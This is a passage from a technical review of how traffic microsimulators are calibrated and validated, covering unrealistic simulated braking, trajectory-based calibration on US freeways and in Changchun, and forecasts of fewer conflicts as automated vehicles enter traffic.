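Many of the less extreme cases may be harmless by-products of how the simulator stops slow vehicles. Its output has about five acceleration values per second, so it apparently updated each vehicle every 0.2 seconds. A car that goes from 2 m/s to a stop in one update brakes at 10 m/s², slightly more than 1g, even if there is no emergency. Consistent with this, vehicles moving at less than 1 mph were braking uncomfortably hard or close to the physical limit 1 per cent of the time.

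The test of jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, missed the problem. Under the framework, jerk above 15 m/s³ is impossible without a crash, and the simulator never exceeded that limit. But the researchers calculated jerk from one-second averages, which can hide an impossible manoeuvre. If a car brakes at 2g for 0.2 seconds and coasts for the rest of the second, its average deceleration is 0.4g and the calculated jerk is about 4 m/s³, below even the threshold for discomfort. The simulator did produce more uncomfortable values than the recordings, 452 compared with 186, out of about 300,000 in each.

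A related test measures how much acceleration fluctuates, and the result depends on the baseline. Between 20 and 25 mph, the root mean square of acceleration was 1.61 m/s² in the simulator, 0.60 in the instrumented car and 0.94 in the repaired recordings. Between 5 and 10 mph, where about 40 per cent of the simulated driving took place, the simulator's figure was 0.84, which is higher than the instrumented car's 0.63 but lower than the 1.01 in the repaired recordings. Xyntarakis and colleagues also criticise the simulator because its vehicles accelerated hardest at about 20 mph, whereas they say real cars should do so at lower speeds. This objection is weak, since the framework's own chart for a BMW also peaks at about 20 mph.

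Impossible braking can distort a safety forecast in either direction, because it adds false near-crashes but also prevents collisions that would happen on a real road. In stream B of the constructed example, the close followers had gaps of 11 m and hit a leader who braked at 6 m/s². If they could brake at 2g after the same one-second reaction, they would all stop with 14 m to spare. The simulator would then record no collisions, even though the gaps would be just as dangerous for real drivers.

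SUMO has a milder version of this problem. In *Enhancing Traffic Safety Analysis with Digital Twin Technology* (2025), a car with realistic brakes and engine response lagged behind the speed the IDM set. SUMO leaves out this delay, so its collision results may be too optimistic.

The simulator could also make an automated vehicle look less safe than it is. If the simulated car ahead stops within a metre, the automated vehicle may hit it even though no real car could have stopped like that.

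### Lane changes

For lane changes, the researchers found that the risk of each manoeuvre was roughly realistic but that there were far too many of them.

The test rated severity by how soon the next driver behind in the target lane would reach the car moving in. In 38 per cent of simulated lane changes, that driver was less than a second away or already beside the car. The share was 51 per cent in the raw recordings and 49 per cent in the repaired ones, so by this measure the simulated lane changes were, if anything, less severe. But nearly 18 per cent of them involved a time to collision under 3 seconds with one of the other surrounding vehicles, compared with 13 per cent on the real road.

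But the simulated drivers changed lanes 8,114 times and the real drivers 1,872 times. Multiplying by the shares above gives about 1,430 lane changes with a time to collision under 3 seconds in the simulator and 240 on the road, or about six times as many in the simulator. A forecast of merging and side-swipe crashes depends on this total as well as on the risk of each manoeuvre.

The misplaced carpool traffic explains only part of the excess. It added lane changes out of the second lane, but vehicles left that lane only 1,126 times in all. In every lane except the carpool lane, lane changes were concentrated about 400 feet into the stretch, which is also where the carpool vehicles moved over. The researchers could not explain this concentration, since speeds hardly differed between those lanes.

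The lane-change data also show that a baseline from elsewhere can be very misleading. In a study of entire commutes, 95 per cent of lane changes fell into the mildest severity category. On I-80, the share was under 5 per cent among real drivers and 10 per cent in the simulator. An analyst with only the commuting data would have concluded that the simulated drivers were much more aggressive than real ones.

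### Speed against density

The last test compares speeds at the same density, and it undermines the claim that the simulator fitted the aggregate data. Above 50 vehicles per mile, simulated traffic moved at about half the speed of real traffic. At 50 vehicles per mile, simulated traffic moved at 11 mph and real traffic at 21 mph. Multiplying density by speed gives a flow of 550 vehicles an hour in a simulated lane and 1,050 in a real one.

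This simulator therefore failed an aggregate comparison, as did the I-80 models fitted driver by driver, so its faults are weak evidence about simulators that pass. Its speeds by lane, or its speeds at a given density, would have been enough to reject it before anyone looked at individual vehicles. Xyntarakis and colleagues say that their results don't represent simulators in general or a model well calibrated to aggregate data. They ran the tests to demonstrate the method.

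The test shows that matching average speed is not enough to validate a simulator, because a simulator can do so while its vehicles do impossible things. An analyst who checked only average speed might well have accepted this one. The test does not provide a reliable estimate of how much simulators exaggerate near-crashes.

It is also unclear whether better calibration would have made the braking realistic. Xyntarakis and colleagues suggest that some vehicle-level properties, such as maximum acceleration, may not depend on calibration. They also suggest that a looser braking limit may have helped the simulator fit the averages, though they did not test this. If it did, pursuing a better aggregate fit would have made the driving less realistic.

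Other simulators show more clearly that a model can match aggregate traffic data without reproducing how individual vehicles move. At the Stuttgart junction, the Krauss model matched the total flow almost exactly but produced thousands of collisions. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), two driver models both scored below 5 on GEH at every junction studied. Vehicles followed almost identical paths under the Wiedemann model, which Vissim uses, but their paths varied much more under the machine-learning model, as those of real drivers do.

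Simulators can also produce too few conflicts. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* (2022) reports that in an hour at one junction in Vissim, the default driver model had 31 of 2,667 vehicles come dangerously close to the vehicle ahead, compared with 210 under a replacement model. This compares two models rather than a model with real traffic, but it is a good reason not to scale down simulated conflicts on the assumption that there are always too many.

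### The proposed validation framework

The companion framework sorts its tests into three groups: safety, vehicle limits and driver comfort, and traffic flow. If recordings from the same road exist, the analyst compares the simulated and real distributions statistically. Otherwise, the analyst uses published values as a rough guide.

| Measure | Reference value |
|---|---|
| Time to collision | risky below about 2 s |
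| Near-crashes | 214 per million miles |
| Braking | about 1g at most, over 2g only in a crash |
| Jerk | over 15 m/s³ only in a crash |
| Lane changes | 0.25 to 0.36 per mile over entire trips |

The braking limit applies to cars everywhere, but the lane-change rate depends on the road. Real drivers on the I-80 stretch changed lanes about 1.7 times per mile, roughly five times the reference value, because the site is short, congested and next to an on-ramp.

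The framework compares whole populations of drivers, which avoids the problems of matching drivers one by one. FHWA's *Validation of Simulation Models Using Vehicle Trajectories* (2015), a presentation on the same project, describes a one-by-one test in which one simulated car drives freely while all the others repeat their recorded movements. Even calibrated models deviated from the real driver's path by at least 20 per cent. Such a test is also meaningful only if the simulated driver is of the same type as the real one.

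Xyntarakis and colleagues call realistic vehicle movement "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for useful policy analysis. A simulator could pass the vehicle-level tests and still produce the wrong counts, queues or travel times, for example because too many vehicles enter the road. They therefore want analysts to use the framework alongside the usual aggregate comparisons.

A model in which vehicles never collide would also pass any upper limit on crashes. Xyntarakis and colleagues separately rule out assessing collision-prevention technology with a simulator that does not model collision risk.

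The full set of tests also requires data that most analysts lack. Hickert and colleagues point out that detector data are available for highways on five continents, while trajectories are expensive to collect on a large scale. Hale and colleagues later used trajectories in the calibration itself. But checking for impossible braking requires only the simulator's output at full time resolution, so any analyst who counts simulated conflicts could do that check first.

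## Adding individual trajectories to the fit, on four US freeways and in a test platform for automated vehicles

Averages may not show how individual drivers behave, so an analyst can add recordings of individual vehicles to the fit. Hale and colleagues did this on four US freeways for the Federal Highway Administration. Simulated headways and lane choices became more realistic at every site, but simulated counts and speeds became less accurate at three. In *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025), Hu, Li and colleagues fitted a platform for testing automated vehicles, first to traffic as a whole and then to individual behaviour. Neither team checked how its simulator performs in dangerous situations.

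### Filming four freeways

In 2019 Hale and colleagues collected aerial video of congested stretches of I-95 in Virginia, I-270 in Maryland, I-15 in California and I-75 in Florida. A helicopter filmed 1.2 miles (1.9 km) of I-75 at once. At each of the other three sites, drones filmed three or four places along the road, and each drone could cover only about 800 feet (244 m). Roadside radar recorded counts and speeds, so the team had both trajectory and aggregate data for every site.

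A neural network located the vehicles in each frame, and software joined the positions into paths. In the first results, some cars drifted off the road in curves, some paths crossed as if one car had driven through another, and one set of timestamps was several hours off. After repairs, the data contained almost no accelerations or decelerations above 10 ft/s² (3 m/s²), the team's limit for realistic values. In the NGSIM data, which include the I-80 recordings, about 10 per cent of the paths had values above that limit.

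This cleaning makes sense for ordinary driving, but the leader in the constructed example brakes at 6 m/s², twice the limit. Hale, Li and colleagues mention in *A Methodology for Vehicle Trajectory-Based Calibration of Microsimulation Models* that the processing also made the paths satisfy "kinematic and safety constraints". The software might therefore treat a real emergency stop as a measurement error and smooth it away.

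### Seven steps from film to parameter values

The team first adjusted the demand by hand until simulated counts roughly matched the real ones, which they describe as "more art than science". All the later fits started from this point, so even the fit they call purely trajectory-based relies on some aggregate data. Then came seven steps:

1. **Inputs:** Choose the parameters to adjust and a few candidate values for each. For I-95, I-75 and I-270, which the team simulated in Vissim, this gave 162 combinations of car-following and lane-changing values. For I-15, in Aimsun, there were 156.
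2. **Search:** Choose a search method. The team ran every candidate ten times with different random numbers.
3. **Outputs:** Choose what to compare. The team used headways and lane numbers and gave them equal weight.
4. **Points:** Decide how often to compare. They did so every 2 seconds in Vissim and every 164 feet (50 m) in Aimsun.
5. **Binning:** Sort real and simulated vehicles into groups by entry lane, exit and vehicle type. In Vissim, the team also separated drivers with short headways from those with long ones.
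6. **Pairing:** Match each simulated vehicle with a real one from the same group that entered within 4 seconds and 200 feet of it. If several qualify, pick one at random. The team used at most 25 pairs per group.
7. **Error:** Calculate the RMSE over all pairs and keep the candidate with the lowest value.

A simulated car has no real counterpart, so it has to be paired with a real car that entered the same lane at nearly the same time. The two at least meet similar traffic, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the driver model.

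To combine headways and lanes into one number, the team divided each difference by the largest one allowed. With equal weights and the 0.5 to 5.0 second headway range from their worked example, the error at one point is

Δ = ½ · |H_real − H_sim| / 4.5 + ½ · |L_real − L_sim| / (number of lanes − 1)

where H is the headway in seconds and L the lane number. Suppose a real driver has a headway of 1.8 seconds, the simulated one has 2.8, and they are in neighbouring lanes of a four-lane road. The headway contributes 0.11 and the lane 0.17, for a total of 0.28. Being one lane off counts as much as a headway error of 1.5 seconds.

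The worked example also leaves out headways below 0.5 seconds. For 5 m cars at 20 m/s, this excludes drivers less than 5 m behind the car ahead, the ones a safety analyst would most want to compare.

Random pairing can also penalise a realistic simulator. Suppose the real road carries stream B from the constructed example, where headways alternate between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds, and a simulator reproduces it exactly. With random pairing, half the pairs match and half differ by 2.4 seconds, so the RMSE of the headways is 1.7 seconds. A simulator that produces stream A, with every headway at 2.0 seconds, scores better because every pair differs by 1.2 seconds, which gives an RMSE of 1.2 seconds. Sorting drivers by headway before pairing them prevents this by matching short headways with short ones. The team did so at three sites but used only one driver type on I-15.

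### What the trajectories improved and what they cost

For comparison, the team also did a traditional calibration. It used the same simulation runs but picked the candidate with the lowest error in radar counts and speeds. A third approach, hybrid calibration, picked the candidate with the lowest value of

w × trajectory error + (1 − w) × aggregate error.

Hale and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and their summary uses 0.5. The three approaches differ only in the rule for choosing among the same candidates, which makes the comparison fair. The researchers acknowledge that their traditional calibration differs from agencies' normal practice.

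The team used 80 per cent of the recorded trajectories for fitting and held back the rest for validation. The next table shows how much each approach reduced trajectory error compared with default driver settings. A minus sign means the error grew.

| Site | Traditional: fitted / held-out data | Trajectory-based: fitted / held-out data | Hybrid: fitted / held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95 | −13% / −12% | 17% / 9% | 13% / 6% |
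| I-75 | 20% / 7% | 59% / 42% | 58% / 52% |
| I-270 | 5% / 3% | 21% / 10% | 11% / 3% |
| I-15 | −3% / 1% | 14% / 14% | 10% / 9% |

The 1 per cent for I-15 is probably a misprint for −1 per cent, because the differences that Hale and colleagues calculate from it are correct only if it is negative.

On I-95, traditional calibration made the counts and speeds more accurate but the trajectories clearly less accurate. Leaving the simulator's driver settings at their defaults would have produced more realistic headways and lane choices there. At the other sites, the effect on held-out trajectories was small. Hale and colleagues conclude that traditional calibration "cannot be trusted to produce realistic vehicle trajectories".

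The reductions in the error of counts and speeds look quite different:

| Site | Traditional | Trajectory-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-95 | 10% | −7% | 3% |
| I-75 | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| I-270 | 7% | −14% | 6% |
| I-15 | 9% | −5% | 6% |

At three sites, the candidate that best fit the trajectories fit counts and speeds worse than the default drivers did. The hybrid kept most of the aggregate improvement at every site except I-95, and Hale and colleagues recommend it as a substantial improvement on current practice. But on I-270, the hybrid fit held-out trajectories no better than traditional calibration did.

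They also write that adding trajectories "can remedy" the problem, which is too strong. After the trajectory-based fit, 58 per cent of the default drivers' error on held-out data remained on I-75, and 86 to 91 per cent remained at the other sites. The simulated drivers became more realistic by this measure, but an analyst still couldn't assume that they drove like real ones.

The experiment shows that improving the averages doesn't reliably improve the trajectories, but it doesn't show how unrealistic the drivers are in a simulator that fits the averages closely. Hale and colleagues warn in their conference abstract that driving behaviour may be "grossly inaccurate" even if the aggregate measures are "spot on". But traditional calibration reduced the aggregate error by only 7 to 25 per cent. To validate the averages, the team compared scatterplots of speed and flow by eye and found a reasonable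 match with "clear room for improvement".

### Why the two goals conflicted

In principle, matching individual trajectories need not conflict with matching aggregate data, because the averages follow from the paths. One likely cause of the conflict is the small number of candidates. If none of the 162 combinations reproduces the road well, the one with the best headways may easily differ from the one with the best counts. Another possible cause is that radar counted all traffic, while the Vissim trajectory comparisons included only passenger cars because there were too few trucks to analyse. Hale and colleagues also wonder whether the film or the radar is more accurate.

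Long, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-scale Car-following Model Calibration for Corridor Based on Trajectory*, found less of a conflict. They filmed 800 feet of a street in Madison, Wisconsin, for 70 minutes with two drones and fitted three car-following models, including the IDM, in three ways. One fit matched individual accelerations, another matched average travel time and fuel consumption, and the third matched all of these. The combined fit was best at both reconstructing the paths and estimating travel time and fuel consumption. The fit to accelerations alone overfitted the data and got the averages wrong.

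Their explanation is that small errors in acceleration accumulate. With one-second time steps, the error in a car's position after t seconds is

position error(t) = Σ (t + 1 − i) × acceleration error(i),

summed over every second i up to t. If a simulated driver accelerates 0.2 m/s² too hard in the first second and nothing corrects it, the car is 12 m too far ahead after a minute. A fit to accelerations registers one small error, but a fit to travel time registers its full effect. In a line of cars, the error can also spread to the drivers behind, as in the I-80 simulations.

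Long and colleagues calculated averages and trajectories from the same paths, so the two could not be inconsistent in the way the radar and film data could be on the freeways. They also matched accelerations, which are especially noisy. It is therefore not surprising that averages improved their fit more than they improved the fit to headways and lane numbers. Neither pair of measures includes time to collision or hard braking.

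### Failed validations and short clips

The freeway models failed their first validation. The trajectory-based fits did no better on held-out trajectories than default or traditionally calibrated drivers, and on I-15 they were 7 per cent worse than the defaults. The Vissim team found bugs in its scripts and began running each candidate ten times. Both teams also found that the fitted and held-out data contained different mixes of vehicles, because they had divided the trajectories at random, ignoring the groups. After they divided each group separately, the models passed.

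Hale and colleagues rightly take this as a reason to validate, since the calibration results had looked fine. But the held-out data had helped shape the method, so passing the second time is weaker evidence. The held-out vehicles also came from the same recordings as the fitted ones, so the test shows only whether a model works for other cars in the same traffic. A stronger test would use data from another day or road.

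Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. On I-75, the hybrid fit reduced the held-out error by 52 per cent, while the purely trajectory-based fit reduced it by only 42 per cent, even though it only had trajectories to match. Hale and colleagues suggest that ten runs and a fifth of the trajectories may have been too few. If chance can produce a difference of ten percentage points on I-75, it could also produce the 3 per cent improvement on I-270.

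The drone clips are probably too short for some purposes. At 55 mph, a car crosses 800 feet in 10 seconds, which allows only five comparisons at 2-second intervals. A stop-and-go wave moving at 17 km/h crosses the same stretch in under a minute, but takes almost seven minutes to cross the 1.2 miles covered by the helicopter. An analyst who sees a wave so briefly can hardly tell whether drivers are amplifying it. The team also left one important Vissim parameter, the spacing of cars in a jam, at its default because the recordings did not contain enough stop-and-go traffic.

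Hale and colleagues suspect that longer trajectories explain the much better results on I-75. This is plausible, but I-75 also had the most trajectories and no off-ramps in the filmed section, while I-270 had managed lanes and many ramps. Cutting the I-75 trajectories into 800-foot pieces and repeating the calibration could show whether length explains the difference.

Helicopters cost much more than drones, but even the drones took a lot of work. Pilots had to coordinate their flights to save battery, and the neural network needed many hand-cropped images of vehicles. Darkness, bad weather and overhead signs also limited what the cameras could record. Hale and colleagues don't give the total hours, but they say the method takes more effort than traditional calibration and needs easier software before many agencies will adopt it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Emerging Data Cleaning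 and Fusion for Traffic Model Calibration* (2024) also discusses the likely opportunities and challenges of using other sources, including probe vehicles and connected vehicles.

### Six models and their forecasts

Agencies usually calibrate a simulator to today's traffic to predict what will happen after something changes. Hale and colleagues cite *Comparison of Simulation Models and the HCM* by Bloomberg, Swenson and Haldors (2003), in which six microsimulation models were all well calibrated to aggregate measures but made widely different forecasts of future conditions.

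Two of the fits to I-24 show how this can happen. A lane can carry about 1,580 vehicles an hour with the simulated drivers from experiment 1.b and nearly 3,000 with those from 1.a. On a road that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour per lane, both sets of drivers would let the traffic through and could roughly match its counts and speeds. If demand grew to 1,700 per lane, a jam would form with the drivers from 1.b but not with those from 1.a. Data collected at 1,200 contain little information about which forecast is right.

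Hale and colleagues consider two explanations for the six models. The analysts may have changed driver parameters in ways that fitted present traffic but had unintended effects at a different demand, or they may have overfitted the models to present conditions. Either would be worrying in a forecast about automated vehicles, where the drivers change as well as the demand.

Trajectories should help, because measured headways would rule out at least one of the two sets of I-24 drivers. But Hale and colleagues had no recordings from before and after a change to a road, so they could not test whether their trajectory-based or hybrid models forecast better.

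### Fitting a platform to an automated vehicle's drive

Hu and colleagues wanted the simulated traffic around an automated vehicle to interact with it realistically. They used data from one automated vehicle, whose sensors recorded its own movements and those of the vehicles it detected nearby. The recording was made for half an hour on 8 June 2023, on a 10.15 km route along an urban expressway in Changchun, China.

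Unlike film of ordinary traffic, this recording shows drivers reacting to an automated vehicle, so it contains some direct evidence of how people behave near one. However, one drive is a very small sample, and the other drivers may not have known that the vehicle was automated.

The calibration has two stages. The first adjusts the number of vehicles entering the road by up to 20 per cent in either direction, to match traffic density and the automated vehicle's average speed. Twelve inputs with four possible values each give almost 17 million combinations. Hu and colleagues ran 64 of them, chosen with an orthogonal array, a table in which every value of one input occurs equally often with every value of any other.

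The second stage adjusts driver behaviour, starting with another 64 runs that cover 20 parameters at four values each. For each parameter, the researchers average the accuracy of the runs at each value and subtract the lowest average from the highest. They keep the ten parameters with the largest differences and tune them with a genetic algorithm, in 15 generations of 20 candidates. The whole procedure takes a little over 400 runs, and nobody has to choose parameters by hand.

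Using so few runs can mislead if the effect of one parameter depends on another. In the researchers' small example, three inputs with two levels each need only four runs. The third input is low whenever the first two are at the same level, and high otherwise. If the model happens to fit well when the first two match, that looks like an effect of the third input. Such interactions are common in driver models. In the IDM, for example, the effect of the maximum acceleration on string stability depends on the headway.

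Hu and colleagues compared their method with an uncalibrated simulator and with a 2015 method that fits only aggregate data. The table shows the nine measures they used, which were part of the fit, and how the new method compared with the 2015 one.

| Measure | Part of the fit? | Result against aggregate-only method |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle's average headway | no | no significant improvement |
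| Surrounding vehicles' average headway | yes | no significant improvement |
| Average gap the automated vehicle moves into when changing lanes | yes | better |
| Average gap surrounding vehicles move into | yes | better |
| Number of cut-ins in front of the automated vehicle | yes | better |
| Traffic density | yes | better |
| Automated vehicle's average speed | yes | better |
| Traffic speed | no | slightly worse |
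| Traffic volume | no | slightly worse |

Hu and colleagues report that the total error of the first five measures was 83.53 per cent lower than with the older method, but their conclusion gives 96.88 per cent for the same comparison without explaining the difference. They report an average improvement of 51.9 per cent over all nine measures, and calibration took 76.75 per cent less time.

The only clear improvements are in measures that the researchers fitted. They report no test on a second drive, so the results show that the procedure can fit this half-hour, but not that the simulated drivers would match real ones on another day. The older method was not designed to match lane changes, so its worse performance on them is unsurprising. A comparison with the hybrid calibration on US freeways would have been more informative.

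Hale and colleagues used the recorded paths only to choose parameter values, and the simulated cars still drove freely and differently in each of the ten runs. Hu and colleagues dismiss such hybrid methods partly because, they say, the methods make vehicles repeat recorded paths without randomness, which did not happen in this study.

The same trade-off appeared in Changchun. Hu and colleagues explain that the second stage can worsen the fit achieved in the first. For example, if it gives drivers a longer following distance, fewer vehicles can get through. They accept a slightly worse match to speeds and volumes because they consider density and the automated vehicle's own progress more important for testing that vehicle. Repeating the first-stage adjustment of traffic inputs might recover some of the lost fit.

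### Only ordinary driving

None of the nine measures concerns crashes, near-crashes, time to collision or hard braking. Hu and colleagues designed their platform to evaluate automated vehicles and mention safety as a reason for calibrating it, but they tested it only on ordinary driving.

Their headway measure would not even distinguish the two streams in the constructed example. The fit uses three averages and a count, although they write about matching the distribution of behaviour. Hale and colleagues' comparison of individual headways is better in this respect, provided the pairing works.

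The count of cut-ins is more relevant to safety, because a car that moves into a short gap can create an emergency. But the researchers treat any difference of one or more as a 100 per cent error, so a simulator with one cut-in too many gets the same score as one with ten too many. The measure also leaves out the speed of the car cutting in.

The choice of driver model may matter even more. Vehicles near the automated one follow a motion planner that weighs safety, efficiency and comfort, and an appendix lists this planner among models for automated vehicles. Tuning the weights can make the simulated drivers more or less assertive, but it seems unlikely to reproduce a driver who looks at a phone and brakes too late.

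Hu and colleagues report remaining errors of 9.0 to 27.4 per cent for their platform. They also cite a 2024 study by Sadid and Antoniou in which a 20 per cent error in reproducing interactions could lead to an error of up to 135 per cent in evaluating safety. The two studies may define error differently, but the comparison gives little reason to assume that the platform's remaining errors are harmless.

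Collecting more of the same data would help only slowly, because at the near-crash rate in the 100-car study, a vehicle would have to drive the Changchun route about 740 times to be involved in a near-crash. Hale and colleagues filmed far more vehicles, but their headways and lane numbers could not have revealed the impossible braking that Xyntarakis and colleagues found in their 2017 safety tests. Researchers at the University of Michigan dealt with the shortage of dangerous events by fitting a simulator to crash and near-crash statistics.

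## Forecasts of fewer conflicts as automated vehicles enter traffic

The Changchun platform tests one automated vehicle at a time. Other researchers put many of them into a calibrated simulation, raise their share of the traffic in steps and count the conflicts at each share. Two influential early studies predicted up to 65 per cent fewer conflicts at a junction in Melbourne and up to 94 per cent fewer on an English motorway. Both results depend much more on assumptions about automated vehicles, or on how the researchers counted conflicts, than on the traffic data used for calibration.

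### From calibrated traffic to a conflict count

Such a forecast usually takes four steps:

1. Calibrate a simulation in which every driver is human, and count its conflicts as a baseline.
2. Give a share of the vehicles a different driving model, which is meant to represent automated vehicles.
3. Export the path of every vehicle, with a position about every tenth of a second.
4. Analyse the paths with the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM), a free program from the Federal Highway Administration.

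FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) presents the program as a way to judge the relative safety of two road designs, including unbuilt ones. Four simulators, including Vissim and Aimsun, could export vehicle paths in the program's format.

At each time step, SSAM projects the vehicles ahead on their current paths at their current speeds and calculates the time to collision, which is how long it would take two of them to overlap. It records a conflict if that time is at most 1.5 seconds and the post-encroachment time is within its default limit of 5 seconds. Post-encroachment time is how long after one vehicle occupies a spot the next one reaches it. Most cars in a queue are less than 5 seconds apart, so the time to collision usually decides whether an encounter counts. SSAM then sorts the conflicts into rear-end, lane-change and crossing types.

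### A junction in Melbourne

In *Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures*, Morando, Tian and colleagues (2018) simulated a large signalised junction in Melbourne and a roundabout in Schenectady, New York. For the junction, they used measured traffic volumes and signal timings from 8 to 9 am. They left Vissim's human drivers at default settings and reported no acceptance test. The roundabout was an example model that came with SSAM.

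They tried two sets of parameters for automated vehicles. AV-1 comes from a study by the consultancy Atkins, and AV-2 from PTV, the company that makes Vissim.

| | Human drivers | AV-1 | AV-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at a standstill | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |
| Headway setting | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.45 s |
| Extra distance before closing up | 4 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| Desired speed at the junction | 65–75 km/h | 69–71 km/h | 69–71 km/h |

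These vehicles follow more closely than the human drivers, which might increase conflicts, but Morando and colleagues also changed the definition of a conflict. An encounter involving a human driver counted if the time to collision was 1.5 seconds or less. They lowered the limit to 1 second or 0.75 seconds for encounters between two automated vehicles, because such vehicles should react faster.

At the junction, with AV-1 vehicles only, conflicts fell by about 20 per cent under the 1-second limit and by 52 per cent under the 0.75-second limit. The driving was the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the limit. At the roundabout, the same change in the limit raised the reduction from 29 to 62 per cent.

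Morando and colleagues do not report how many conflicts the automated vehicles would have had under the human limit of 1.5 seconds. The number at the junction must be at least about 690 an hour, the count under the 1-second limit, compared with 863 in the all-human baseline. If enough encounters fell between 1 and 1.5 seconds, the automated vehicles had more conflicts than the human drivers they replaced.

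The counts for mixed traffic, with AV-1 vehicles and the 0.75-second limit, show where the reduction occurs:

| Share of automated vehicles | Both automated | One of each | Both human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 863 | 863 |
| 25% | 24 | 327 | 366 | 716 |
| 50% | 86 | 389 | 148 | 623 |
| 75% | 182 | 286 | 42 | 510 |
| 100% | 412 | – | – | 412 |

If automated vehicles were no different from human drivers and made up a quarter of the vehicles, 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent of all conflicts, or about 324, would involve an automated vehicle and a human driver. The simulation produced 327, so by this measure an automated vehicle was about as likely to get into a conflict with a human driver as another human would have been. At the roundabout, the same calculation gives 168 mixed conflicts, but the simulation produced 270, and the total number of conflicts did not fall.

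### The M1 motorway

Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou, in *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles on Motorways*, calibrated their simulation much more carefully. They modelled both directions of the M1 between junctions 19 and 21, near Leicester, for the hour before noon on each weekday. They used minute-by-minute loop-detector data from 2016 for calibration and from 2017 for validation. The model passed the usual acceptance tests for GEH and travel times.

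They then fitted the Vissim model to a safety measure, time to collision. A car with a radar had driven the route for 156 minutes in total, and they compared half of this recording with the simulation. They got the best match by changing a single parameter, which governs how early a driver begins to slow down for the vehicle ahead. In a statistical test, the recorded and simulated distributions of time to collision did not differ significantly on any weekday.

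This goes further than an acceptance test, but it's a weak check on conflicts. The test compares whole distributions, and 78 minutes of driving in free-flowing traffic probably contain very few times to collision below 1.5 seconds. The radar data also cover only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, but 91 per cent of the baseline conflicts in the simulation involved a lane change.

The automated vehicles follow each other at a gap of 0.6 seconds. If the vehicle ahead has a human driver, the automated vehicle searches the next lane up to 200 m ahead for another automated vehicle and moves in behind it if there is room. This creates platoons, some with more than 15 vehicles. The same 1.5-second threshold defines a conflict for both human-driven and automated vehicles.

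Papadoulis and colleagues predict 12 to 47 per cent fewer conflicts, depending on the weekday, when 25 per cent of vehicles are automated, and 90 to 94 per cent fewer when all are. They say that a given reduction in conflicts does not imply the same reduction in crashes.

Nearly all of the reduction is in lane-change conflicts. Over all weekdays, total conflicts fell from 5,212 to 354. Applying the published percentages for each conflict type to these totals gives a drop from about 4,730 to 200 in lane-change conflicts, and from about 480 to 155 in rear-end conflicts. With a 25 per cent share of automated vehicles, the same calculation gives a rise in rear-end conflicts to about 740, although total conflicts fall by 37 per cent.

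The forecast depends mostly on how often human drivers in Vissim cut in too closely and on a rule that keeps automated vehicles in platoons. The rate of close cut-ins could not be checked against the radar data. Papadoulis and colleagues suggest that when automated vehicles made up a high share of traffic, the platoons kept human drivers in their own lanes, with little exposure to automated vehicles.

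Traffic also slowed. The average Monday trip took 727 seconds with human drivers and 874 seconds with automated vehicles only, because slow vehicles at the head of long platoons held up the rest. Some of the predicted safety gain may come from everyone driving at the same lower speed. An all-human simulation with a lower speed limit would have helped to test this.

### The same forecast without a simulation

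A simple calculation comes close to the M1 forecast. It assumes that automated vehicles never have conflicts and that they replace human drivers at random. If their share is p, both vehicles in an encounter have human drivers with probability (1 − p)², so conflicts fall by 1 − (1 − p)². The next table compares this with the simulation, again over all weekdays.

| Share of automated vehicles | Human–human conflicts, simulated | Human–human conflicts, calculated | Total reduction, simulated | Total reduction, calculated |
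|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,135 | 2,932 | 37% | 44% |
| 50% | 1,342 | 1,303 | 70% | 75% |
| 75% | 344 | 326 | 89% | 94% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 93% | 100% |

The calculation uses no data about the M1 except the number of conflicts in the baseline, and that number cancels out of the percentages. It doesn't explain why the reduction at a 25 per cent share was 12 per cent on Wednesdays and 47 per cent on Fridays. But for the average forecast, the simulation adds little to the assumption that automated vehicles hardly ever get into conflicts, and a better fit to the loop-detector data would not have changed this.

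*A safety assessment of mixed fleets with Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) also used a calibrated Vissim model and a purpose-built control algorithm. With automated vehicles at 90 per cent of traffic, the study predicts that conflicts fall by 100 per cent at a junction with priority rules, 98 per cent at a roundabout, 81 per cent at a diverging diamond interchange and 48 per cent at a junction with signals. The calculation that assumes automated vehicles have no conflicts gives a reduction of 99 per cent at that share, which is again close to the forecasts for the priority junction and the roundabout. At the signalised junction, the automated vehicles must have had some conflicts or caused some for others.

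### Assumed headways and reaction times

If two vehicles brake equally hard, a gap of 0.6 seconds is safe when the rear vehicle reacts in 0.1 seconds but dangerous when it takes a second. On the simulated M1, the control program receives the exact speed and position of nearby vehicles ten times a second and sets its own vehicle's acceleration for the next step. The simulation has no sensor errors, and Papadoulis and colleagues left out hardware faults and cases where the automation stops working.

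With such reactions, close following almost never registers as a conflict. At 30 m/s, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 18 m, so the time to collision drops to 1.5 seconds only if the vehicle behind is 12 m/s faster. If the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does the same a tenth of a second later, the difference in speed is 0.6 m/s and the time to collision is about 30 seconds. If the follower took a full second to react, it would hit the leader.

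The same short headway can produce very different forecasts depending on how the researcher models it. Papadoulis and colleagues warn that shortening the headway in Vissim's own driver model, as Morando and colleagues did, may produce too many conflicts. Morando and colleagues mention an earlier study for the Texas Department of Transportation that had the opposite bias because its automated vehicles were more cautious than human drivers and so had fewer conflicts.

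Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, is already available in ordinary cars, so road tests could show how closely and steadily an automatic system follows. Neither study checked its values against such tests. The two most important things to measure would be the delay between the leader's braking and the follower's, which has to be shorter than 0.6 seconds for the M1 platoons to be safe, and whether a line of such cars is string stable. If it isn't, the vehicles at the end of a long platoon have to brake much harder than those at the front. A controller modelled as copying the leader's speed almost instantly avoids this problem, but only because the researcher has assumed that there is almost no delay.

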